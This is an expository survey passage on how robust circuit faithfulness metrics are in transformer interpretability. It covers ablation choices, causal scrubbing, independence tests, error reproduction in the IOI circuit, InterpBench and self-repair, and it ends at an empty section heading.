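*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, by Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, examines how much circuit faithfulness scores depend on the experimenter's choices. It lists six choices that define an ablation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or learned features |
| Type of part | Nodes (a component's whole output), edges (what one component passes to one other), or complete paths from input to output |
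| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the activation from another input |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the part is outside the circuit |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a normal run, or restore it in a corrupted run |
| Set | The circuit or its complement |

No two of the seven earlier papers compared had made the same six choices. It matters whether we restore the circuit's activations in a corrupted run or ablate the circuit's complement in a normal run. Restored signals can also travel through connections outside the circuit. Ablating the complement blocks those connections, so it is a stricter test of whether the circuit is enough by itself.

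Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit. The original 87% score came from mean-ablating nodes, treating token positions separately. But Wang and colleagues had described the circuit as a set of edges, and ablating edges gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

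The version closest to the published hypothesis ablates edges and respects token positions, and its median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means that the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's does, so the omitted parts, on balance, weakened the model's preference for that name. This contradicts the claim that the omitted parts don't matter. It also makes a score near 100% harder to trust, because helpful and harmful omissions can cancel out.

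The faithfulness score even depends on how it is averaged across prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took a percentage, but one could instead take a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.6 and 0.5. The first method gives 4.1/4.1, or 100%, while the second averages 90% and 500% to give 295%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the IOI data. The score rose steadily with the number of sentences in the reference set used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the names came in the order B, A, B than in the order A, B, B.

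The middle half of the faithfulness scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, tested on IOI and two other tasks, the worst scores came from prompts on which the whole model's behaviour was close to zero. Dividing by such a small number turns a small error into a huge percentage. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others. Finding a separate circuit for each prompt didn't remove the extreme scores, so averaging over dissimilar prompts was not the main cause. This explains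 the outliers well, but it doesn't explain a median well over 100%, because a few extreme values barely move a median.

The replacement value can also change the baseline in the formulas, which is the performance of the fully ablated model. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they mean-ablated the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as random guessing would. With resample ablation it was never right, because the other prompt always named a player of a different sport and the copied activations pushed the model toward that sport.

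### Untested edges

Many newer methods select edges automatically, so the difference between nodes and edges matters more. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this difference in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained six random words, then ten others, then the first five again, and the model had to supply the sixth. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the edges and removes each one whose resample ablation changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

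One study ran ACDC separately on common and rare words and defined the core as the edges selected under every condition. When only those edges were kept, accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the models. When every outgoing edge of any component that contributed at least one core edge was kept, accuracy ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. This more permissive test raised accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. According to the study, most circuit studies use a permissive test of this kind. Such a test does not check a large group of independence claims, those about missing edges that start from components in the circuit.

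For the IOI circuit, the stricter edge test raised the score instead, presumably because the extra edges it cut had been reducing the correct answer's lead. So neither test's score is a safe lower bound on the other's.

The accuracy of the full circuits also depended on the replacement value. With resample ablation, it averaged 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models. With mean ablation, it was between 0.14 and 0.68 across the five models, and with zero ablation it fell to near chance in the three largest. In the IOI experiments, mean ablation had given the higher scores. The order probably reversed because ACDC had chosen these edges using resample ablation, so the circuits fit that test best.

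### An edge that carries only position

It is hard to say which of two conflicting scores is right in a trained model, so Miller and colleagues turned to the compiled Tracr model described earlier, which computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input y, x, z, x, w, it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Its attention head has one edge from the MLP and another directly from the input. The head uses the second edge only for the position of each token.

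1. To resample-ablate the edge, run the model on another input, such as z, w, w, y, x, and record what the edge carries.
2. Run the model on the original input, but give the head the recorded values through this edge.
3. The tokens differ between the two inputs, but the third position has the same position code in both. The head therefore gets the same positions as before, and the output doesn't change.

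Zero ablation erases the position codes and does change the output. The edge is therefore necessary under zero ablation and dispensable under resample ablation.

Resampling could never have revealed this dependence. A missing arrow from A to B is a claim about every value of A, but resampling only substitutes values that A takes on some input. If the part of A that B uses is the same on every input, resampling never changes that part, so the test can't detect that B depends on it.

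This had already affected a comparison of methods. The ACDC paper included the edge in the reference circuit it used to grade ACDC and two other algorithms, although all three used or approximated resample ablation. None of them fully recovered the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed the edge from the reference circuit and adapted the other two algorithms to work with edges instead of nodes, and all three then scored perfectly.

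Both reference circuits are correct, because leaving out an edge means only that the output doesn't depend on it under a particular ablation. The independence claim for the position edge is spurious if the interventions include setting the edge to zero, but not if they include only resampling. An engineer who deleted the edge to simplify the model would be setting it to zero, and the model would stop working even though the circuit without that edge is perfectly faithful under resampling.

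### Circuits tested on other versions of the same task

The claim also depends on the set of prompts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding (answering questions such as which object is in box D). The variants changed the complexity, syntax or subject matter, for instance by using three names instead of two. For each variant they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise in their estimates. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

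| Task | Circuits transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One circuit in Qwen had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Some parts of the model outside the circuit therefore made little difference to the first question but were essential to the second. The one-way transfers are harder to interpret, because one variant may use everything the other uses and more, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap.

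A circuit found on a mixed dataset can get high faithfulness scores even when it combines more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues ran the same procedure on equal numbers of addition and entity-binding prompts in Llama. The circuit found on addition alone had scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone had scored 0.12 on addition, so each was nearly useless for the other task. The circuit from the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the single-task circuits scored on their own tasks. About 15% of its edges came only from the addition circuit and 55% only from the entity-binding circuit.

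### Different circuits with the same score

Repeating a circuit search on new examples often produces a different circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each group of words, with new prompts each time. In the smallest Pythia model, 68–73% of edges recurred in all three circuits, but in the largest only 21–27% did. Yet a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's prompts as on its own, with the ratio of the two accuracies between 0.990 and 1.017.

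In the models above 70 million parameters, 52–79% of edges were absent from at least one other circuit that performed equally well, so an edge's absence from a circuit can't reliably mean that the network doesn't use it. A more defensible reading is that the model can do without that edge as long as the edges in the circuit remain. Majority voting, which keeps the edges that most runs select, raised accuracy by about five percentage points, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend it for identifying stable structure.

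Some of the instability comes from how the algorithms score edges. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 examples from a pool of about 10,000 and compared the circuits found on each. With their own scoring rule, the circuits overlapped at least as much as with the standard rule, and often more. The instability caused by rewording prompts is harder to fix. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can have any number of templates.

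Low overlap alone is weak evidence for that conclusion, since the Pythia circuits also overlapped little and still worked on one another's prompts. Transfer tests such as those by Rai and colleagues are stronger evidence. Wu and colleagues do report one striking failure of transfer. They used a circuit found on one prompt to push the model towards plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

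### Small circuits of neurons

Some recent circuits score well on both faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with four sentence templates, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the verb should be plural. They selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences per template and tested on 40 others. Under mean ablation, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. The two scores together are much better evidence than faithfulness alone, because the remaining MLP neurons had little effect on the answer while the circuit ran and did not do the task without it.

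The result covers the neurons more fully than the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues also pruned edges, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. The candidates for the 200-neuron circuit were all MLP neurons, so its scores don't indicate which attention heads matter.

A faithfulness score can be inflated if the baseline ablates parts of the network that the circuit test leaves intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) tests neuron circuits for arithmetic by ablating the MLP neurons outside the circuit from layer 16 onwards. It leaves all the attention heads and earlier neurons intact, but for the baseline m(∅) it ablates every head and every MLP neuron. Suppose the whole model scores 4, the baseline scores 0, and ablating all the later neurons leaves a score of 2. A circuit with no neurons would then have a faithfulness of 0.5.

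Small neuron circuits may also describe a few templates better than they describe a task. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks in five models, then defined the task circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of those circuits. For heads and whole MLPs, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit, but for neurons it covered only 3.9%. However, the circuits of heads and MLPs were less specific to their task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points for neurons. Calling something "the addition circuit" may suggest that other tasks don't depend on it, and for circuits of heads and MLPs that was usually false. The main findings held under both zero and mean ablation.

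### Whether different ablations ask different questions

Miller and colleagues argue that conflicting scores need not be a defect, because researchers can use each ablation to answer a different question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include whatever determines that the next word should be a name. If the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between the names, mean ablation is more suitable. Neither ablation is wrong, and a researcher can report both scores.

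The choice of ablation doesn't always matter. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that must infer from examples that it should add one to every sum. Ablating the attention heads identified as responsible for this behavior reduced accuracy on the altered task to 0% and restored accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the ablation used zeros, means or values specific to each prompt. By contrast, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone identified the IOI backup heads with a score of 0.603 under zero ablation and 0.753 under mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance.

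*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against causal scrubbing, a stricter test that swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap should make no difference. It argues that unusual activations matter only if the circuit depends on supposedly irrelevant parts, and that they should then harm performance far more often than they help. It concedes that one of causal scrubbing's two conditions alone was much harder to satisfy, and that mean ablation can remove variation the model needs. The IOI results give reason to doubt that harm is far more common than help, because ablating everything outside the circuit often made the circuit outperform the model.

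If different ablations test different things, "this circuit is 87% faithful" is incomplete unless it names the ablation, and a good score under one ablation doesn't support the claim that an edge is absent under another. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by edges should be tested with edge ablations, and one defined at particular token positions with ablations that respect those positions. But the IOI score also changed with the number of reference sentences and the order of averaging. Neither corresponds to a different question about the network, so differences in what the ablations test don't explain all of the variation.

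## Direct tests of whether the rest of the network is irrelevant

A faithfulness score compares averages, so it can be near 100% even when the omitted parts change the answer on many prompts, if the changes cancel out. More direct tests randomise everything that should not matter, look for a statistical relation between the model and the circuit's complement, or check whether the circuit repeats the model's mistakes.

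### Causal scrubbing

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. If an explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before when we replace an activation with its value on any other input that is equivalent under the explanation. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted replacements at once.

According to the explanation of the three-digit adder, neurons L₁ hold S₁ = x + y, another group L₂ holds w = z, and no other neuron in that layer matters.

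1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and work out the high-level values, S₁ = 3 and w = 3.
2. Give L₁ the activations it has on a random input with the same S₁, such as (3, 0, 8).
3. Give L₂ the activations it has on another random input with the same w, such as (9, 4, 3).
4. Give every other neuron in the layer its activation on a completely random input, such as (7, 7, 1).
5. Let the network finish, and measure its error against the base input's correct answer, 6.
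6. Repeat for many base inputs, and compare the average error with that of the unmodified network.

If the explanation is right, the output is still 6. If L₁ already held the total of all three numbers and the network passed it on, the output would be 11. If the network used any of the supposedly irrelevant neurons, the activations from (7, 7, 1) would probably change the output.

In deeper networks, the procedure works backwards from the output and resamples the inputs of each copied activation in the same way. A component that feeds two later components gets a separate copy for each, so the test can mix more inputs than swaps within an ordinary run could. This copying can also make the computation grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

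Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should change nothing, whereas ordinary interchange interventions usually change a high-level variable. It uses the high-level model only to choose the swaps. It also randomises the activations that have no counterpart in the explanation, while interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is normally measured with those activations computed as usual.

Swapping many parts at once can expose errors that single swaps miss. Suppose a network has five neurons that each compute whether a number is between 5 and 10, and the network outputs the majority answer. In a false explanation, two neurons check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, one checks both, and the output is "true" if at least four agree. Under this explanation, the first two neurons don't depend on whether the number exceeds 10.

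Swapping one neuron at a time gives an IIA of 100%, because a single neuron can't change the output of either the network or the explanation. Scrubbing the network with the inputs 1, 7 and 18, using 7 as the base, lets each neuron in the first pair take its activation from 7 or 18, and each in the second pair from 1 or 7. Each of the four is therefore "on" only half the time, and the network gives the wrong answer in 5/16 of the runs. Interchange interventions on several neurons at once would also reveal the error.

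### False explanations that survive scrubbing

The explanation determines which swaps the test may make, so a vague explanation is less likely to fail than a specific one. If someone claims that every activation matters, along with all the information in it, the test can make no swaps and the explanation always passes. This explanation corresponds to the trivial model in the addition experiment by Pîslar and colleagues, which scored 100% at every layer.

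Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two procedures that compute the same function inside a single box of the diagram. If part of a network sorts a list, the explanation "this part sorts" passes whether the network uses merge sort or quicksort. The explanation is fine as a claim that the part sorts, but a reader would be mistaken to assume that the part uses the most obvious algorithm and has the independences that algorithm would imply.

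The most serious failure is cancellation, because it allows explanations to pass the test even when they are wrong about the network's input-output behavior. Suppose a network should add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always −1 or +1, but returns the correct sum plus 2. A false explanation omits the last entry, so scrubbing replaces that entry at random.

| Last entry before and after the swap | Share of cases | Error |
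|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1/2 | 2 |
| +1 becomes −1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 1/4 | 4 |

The swap changed the output in half of the cases, so the claim that the last entry doesn't matter is false. But the average error is still 2, the same as before scrubbing, so the explanation appears perfect. The changes can cancel out in the average because some of the swaps correct the network's own mistake. Cancellation is therefore more likely on tasks that a network performs badly. Comparing each output with the network's original output on the same input, instead of comparing average errors, would reveal the changes.

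### Testing whether the complement's score is independent of the model's

Causal scrubbing needs an explanation of what each part computes, but many circuits come only as a list of components or edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed a test for these. They reason that if a circuit is solely responsible for a task, the complement can't do the task without it, so the complement's performance should be unrelated to the model's. Their null hypothesis is that

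score of the complement on X is statistically independent of score of the model on X,

where X is a random prompt. To measure dependence they use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Roughly speaking, HSIC is large when pairs of prompts that have similar scores in the model also tend to have similar scores in the complement. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it can detect relationships that don't follow a straight line.

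1. Score the intact model on every prompt.
2. Ablate the circuit and score what remains on the same prompts.
3. Compute the HSIC of the two lists of scores.
4. Shuffle the model's scores among the prompts many times, recomputing the HSIC each time.
5. Take the share of shuffles with a higher HSIC than the original pairing. This is the p-value.

A circuit fails if the p-value is below 0.05, which rejects independence. Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two come from compiled Tracr models, one that computes the fraction of tokens that are "x" and one that reverses a short sequence. The induction circuit, in a two-layer model, continues repeated text, such as completing "Petunia Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". The greater-than circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. The docstring circuit, in a four-layer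 model, supplies the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The sixth is the IOI circuit.

| Circuit | HSIC | p-value | Independence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass |
| Tracr, reversal | 0.000 | 1.000 | Pass |
| Induction | 0.001 | 0.669 | Pass |
| IOI | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Docstring | 0.001 | 0.01 | Fail |
| Greater-than | 0.000 | 0.000 | Fail |

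The caption of the paper's summary table reverses the meaning of the ticks and crosses, but the appendix confirms that keeping the null hypothesis counts as a pass.

Two further tests concern other properties of the circuits. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. None of the four circuits from trained models passed. The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 3–10%. The minimality test checks for unnecessary edges by comparing the effect of removing each edge with the effect of removing a random edge that the experimenters had added. The Tracr and induction circuits passed, while the IOI and greater-than circuits failed.

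The preprint by Shi and colleagues contradicts itself about the docstring circuit. Its main text says that the circuit passes the minimality test, but its appendix says that only the induction and Tracr circuits pass, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the random ones. The main text of the NeurIPS version still counts docstring as a pass. The contradiction affects only whether the circuit includes edges it doesn't need. It doesn't affect the circuit's failure on the independence test, which concerns what the circuit leaves out.

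The circuits that failed are still much better than random ones. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the model. For all four circuits from trained models, removing the circuit did more damage than removing an equally large random part of the rest of the network.

Oddly, for IOI and greater-than, replacing only the circuit's activations with those from a corrupted prompt did more damage than replacing the whole model's. The damage would be the same if the rest of the network had no effect. Shi and colleagues found no such pattern under zero ablation and warn that the corrupted prompts may introduce artefacts.

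### What the independence test can and cannot establish

A failed test doesn't imply that the complement can do the task, because the prompt affects both scores. Some templates or names may be easier than others, which could make the two scores rise and fall together. In IOI, for example, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found systematically higher faithfulness scores for one order of the names. If corrupted prompts keep the original template, its difficulty can also affect the scores through the ablated activations.

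A made-up example with two equally common templates shows how much the two properties can differ. The scores are logit differences, so a positive score means the model gives the right answer.

| | Easy template | Hard template | Independent of the model's score? | Gives the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5 | 3 | | Always |
| Complement A | −0.8 | −1.2 | No | Never |
| Complement B | 2 | 2 | Yes | Always |

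Complement A fails the test even though it is useless at the task, while complement B passes because its score never varies, even though it does the task perfectly without the circuit. The independence test therefore doesn't replace the completeness score described earlier, which would detect the problem with complement B.

Difficulty is a reasonable objection to the IOI result, but it can be tested. Shi and colleagues shuffled scores across all prompts, whereas shuffling them only among prompts with the same template and name order would keep those sources of difficulty fixed. Difficulty would be the likely explanation if the dependence then disappeared, and the case against the circuit would be stronger if it remained.

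Passing is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a high p-value may mean only that the test had too little data to detect a dependence. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this happens. With 40 independent prompts, for example, an ordinary correlation test at the 5% level would miss a true correlation of 0.3 slightly more than half the time. The induction dataset has 40 sequences, although each can contain several places to test. The rounded HSIC is 0.001 for both induction and IOI, so the p-values do not show that one dependence is much smaller than the other.

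The Tracr results are even weaker evidence about the complement. A compiled model gets every answer right, apart from rounding, so its score hardly varies. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so these circuits would pass the independence test almost regardless of what their complements did. We know the Tracr circuits are correct because of how the compiler built them, not because they passed this test.

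The choice of ablation may also explain part of the pattern. All three circuits that passed were tested with zero ablation, while all three that failed were tested with activations from corrupted prompts. Zeroing a circuit can also damage later parts of the complement, which would hide an ability the complement keeps under a gentler ablation. Testing all six circuits with both ablations would separate the two explanations.

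A more useful test would set a tolerance in advance and try to show that the complement's effect is smaller. Passing this test would support a limit on the size of the dependence, rather than just a report that none was found. The test would also avoid rejecting a useful circuit merely because a large dataset had revealed a tiny effect.

### Whether circuits repeat the model's errors

If the rest of the network is irrelevant, the circuit should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tests this by measuring how often the circuit agrees with the model, separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. When the model is wrong, the circuit counts as agreeing only if it gives the same wrong answer.

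The separation matters because errors are rare. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right name would agree with it 99.1% of the time without repeating a single error. Every error the circuit fails to repeat is a counterexample to the independence claim, because the circuit is running on the same prompt and changing the state of the complement has changed the answer.

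Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit and circuits found by three automated methods agreed with the model on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. The automated methods were ACDC, EAP-IG (which estimates the importance of edges from gradients) and Edge Pruning (which learns which edges to switch off).

| IOI circuit | Faithfulness, mean ablation | Errors repeated, mean ablation | Errors repeated, resample ablation |
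|---|---|---|---|
| Published circuit, 26 heads | 0.96 | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.49 | 11.4% | 17.6% |

The automated methods were designed to match the model's full output distribution, even on prompts the model got wrong, so an objective that rewards only correct answers can't explain the gap. Resample ablation reproduced more of the model's errors, but it also lowered the published circuit's agreement with the model on correct prompts to 91.2%.

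The circuits may agree with the model less often on errors because the model's preference tends to be weak there, so any small disturbance could reverse it. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct prompts on which the model's preference was equally strong to within 0.1 logits. Under mean ablation, the published circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9% of the matched correct prompts and only 14.8% of the matched errors. The gap also remained in all the other IOI comparisons, though for EAP-IG under resample ablation it shrank from 46 to 22 percentage points.

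The gap is also partly due to errors being rare in the data used to find circuits. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuits reproduced 37.0% of errors instead of 9.3%, but agreement on correct prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Google's Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples used for the search, but a circuit with 1% of the edges still preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices and only 54.4% of its errors.

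The gap between errors and correct answers isn't large on every task. On docstring prompts under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers. Under resample ablation, both figures were 66.3%. On the harder science questions with Llama-3.1 8B, a circuit with 2% of the edges preserved 80.0% of correct choices and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct choices that were about as close as the errors. The lower rate on errors there was mostly due to how close those choices were.

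A worse circuit can also produce a smaller gap. For the hand-built docstring circuit, switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct prompts fell from 77.1% to 47.2%. Reports of the gap should therefore include both agreement rates.

### Restoring the heads that matter for errors

Zhang and colleagues then looked for omitted heads that would help the published IOI circuit reproduce the model's errors. They searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a token position and added 63 of them to the circuit. They tested on 26,000 new prompts, including 225 on which the model made errors.

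| Circuit | Errors repeated | Agreement on correct prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Published circuit | 14.2% | 99.34% |
| Published circuit with a constant bias towards the subject's name | 20.4% | 98.93% |
| Published circuit with random additions of the same structure | 17.3–41.3% | |
| Published circuit with the 63 selected additions | 75.1% | 98.93% |

The published circuit favours the right name too strongly, so any push towards the wrong one would reproduce some of the model's errors. The bias control tested whether this explains the effect of the selected heads. It applied a constant push, set to reduce agreement on correct prompts by as much as the heads did, and recovered very few errors. The heads must therefore carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong. They also helped under resample ablation, raising error reproduction from 40.9% to 60.9%, although the search had used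 mean ablation.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers. Its overall agreement with the model therefore rose by only about 0.1 percentage points, and that average alone would have made the additions look almost worthless. The loss of correct answers may also be slightly larger than it was on this test set, since agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 points on another 5,200 prompts.

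Some of the restored heads reveal a spurious independence between the object in the sentence and the predicted name. The published account of IOI gives the object no role, so "gave a bone to" and "gave a snack to" should lead to the same name. Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads read from the object with the corresponding information from a prompt about a snack. This corrected 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

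Much of this effect passes through heads already in the circuit. When Zhang and colleagues held the outputs of the S-inhibition heads fixed, 68 of the 107 corrections disappeared. The published circuit therefore had the right heads for this part of the computation but omitted an input that can make them favour the wrong name. A separate route runs through five first-layer heads that alter how later heads retrieve the correct name. Transferring its effect on those later heads was enough to reproduce 35 of the 137 errors.

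These omissions matter a great deal for diagnosing GPT-2's failures, but they may not matter for a short account of how it usually succeeds, since it fails on fewer than 1% of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend requiring an explanation of the model's behaviour to reproduce its errors, but they don't consider this sufficient, because a circuit could give the same wrong answers for different reasons.

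### An in-context learning circuit that grew from 67 heads to 189

Newer work on larger models has run into the same difficulty. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied how a model infers a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. For instance, a prompt may label pleasant sentences "foo" and unpleasant ones "bar", then end with an unlabelled sentence. Their main model, Qwen3-4B-Base, has 1,152 attention heads.

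According to Gao and Gao, heads in the middle layers store the category of each example at its label. Other heads, called readers, compare these categories with that of the final sentence and copy the matching label. Gao and Gao initially named 67 heads for these and related roles. To test whether these heads were enough, they replaced the outputs of all other heads at the final position and measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label.

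| Heads kept | How Gao and Gao chose the additions | Result with arbitrary labels |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | | Unnamed heads in layers 20–27 still mattered |
| 79 | Removed heads one at a time and added 12 that lowered the margin | About 50–60% of the margin remained under resample ablation |
| 189 | Repeated the search on prompts with meaningful labels and added 110 more | The margin was more than twice the intact model's |

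The circuit almost tripled in size, to 189 heads (16% of the model's total), before it could maintain the behaviour without the other heads. The corresponding circuits grew from 95 heads to 122 in SmolLM3-3B and from 94 to 163 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Gao and Gao call the final circuit complete within the layers where the mechanism operates, because removing the remaining heads there no longer lowers the margin. In that sense, it includes enough of the heads that support the answer. But the omitted heads still matter. Removing them more than doubles the margin, so on balance they work against the answer, as the parts outside the IOI circuit do. An explanation that left them out would predict the right label but greatly overstate the model's confidence in it.

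With meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", the circuit matched the intact model more closely. The part of the margin that follows the examples was 2.87 in the intact model and 0.16 lower in the 189-head circuit under resample ablation, a difference within the margin of error. Under mean ablation, it was 0.97 higher in the circuit than in the intact model.

The missing contribution was hard to find because much of it was spread thinly across many heads, so omitting any one of them seemed reasonable. Of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers, 636 changed the margin by no more than 0.02 when removed alone. But removing all those outside the 79-head circuit together reduced the margin by 0.16 or 0.29, depending on the labels, which is at least a quarter of the intact margin.

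The result of the resample test also depends on which prompts supply the replacement activations. Gao and Gao's first version often took them from a prompt with the same sentences and rule but different label words. This leaked information about the answer, and the 79-head circuit appeared to outperform the full model by 0.49 on one set of prompts. After they corrected the test, the circuit fell short of the full model by 0.28.

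Even the corrected test covers only the final position. All heads ran normally at earlier positions, where the model stores the categories of the examples. The test therefore supports a claim about which heads are enough to read the stored categories, but not about which are enough to store them. Gao and Gao rely on separate patching experiments for their account of storage.

### Networks with a known irrelevant complement

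Nobody has a complete list of the components that matter in a trained model, so a failed test doesn't show how many of them a circuit wrongly omits. *InterpBench* (2024) provides small transformers designed to make this count possible. It contains 85 transformers based on Tracr programs and one six-layer transformer with four heads per layer, trained on a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

Unlike ordinary Tracr models, these transformers get their weights from training. The method, strict interchange intervention training, adds a second requirement to the interchange intervention training described earlier. The ordinary version directly constrains only the aligned components, so a head outside the intended circuit could still affect the answer.

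| Component swapped | Required result |
|---|---|
| Aligned with a high-level variable | The output changes as the high-level model predicts |
| Not aligned with any variable | The output stays the same |

Strict interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of swaps of non-aligned components that leave the output unchanged. Training continued until both strict and ordinary IIA reached 100% on the validation data.

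Researchers can then run a circuit-finding method on one of these models and compare the result with the known circuit. Suppose the true circuit has five heads, and the method returns four, of which three are correct. The two missing heads are spurious independences, and the one extra head is an invented dependence. A faithfulness score would combine these errors into one number and might hide both.

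The guarantee holds only for the swaps used in training and validation. For models that output a number, *InterpBench* counts a swap as having an effect only if the output changes by at least 0.05, so smaller effects could accumulate unnoticed. A non-aligned component could also supply the same value on every input. Interchanges would never change that value, but zero ablation would, as with the position edge in the Tracr model.

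A perfect validation score also does not rule out rare failures. The validation sets contain roughly 4,000 to 24,000 inputs. If 4,000 independent swaps all succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 1,300. The true bound is somewhat weaker because training stopped when the model reached 100% on that same data.

The *InterpBench* models are most useful for comparing methods, since a method that omits necessary heads when the answer is known is likely to do so elsewhere. They can't be used to estimate how often the components outside a circuit are irrelevant in ordinary language models, because they were trained to have that property. The IOI and in-context learning results suggest that ordinary training often doesn't produce it. Finding a circuit could therefore be harder in a language model, even for a method that scores perfectly on *InterpBench*, because many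 of the omitted components have small effects instead of none.

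## Backup components and interactions between parts

A test that removes one component at a time assumes that the other components behave as before. In the IOI circuit, however, the backup name movers take over the copying when Wang and colleagues knock out the three name movers. Testing either group alone would therefore suggest that the task hardly depends on it, but removing both groups reduces performance far more.

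McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, reported similar behaviour in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. For the first, they converted the layer's output directly into logits to see how much it added to the model's top answer. For the second, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far that answer's logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the logit fell by less than the layer had directly added, although it should have fallen by at least that much, since the replacement removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

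The later layers were partly compensating for the ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while several MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones. The developers had trained the model without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, so self-repair can arise without any training that rewards it.

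### Measuring an interaction with four runs

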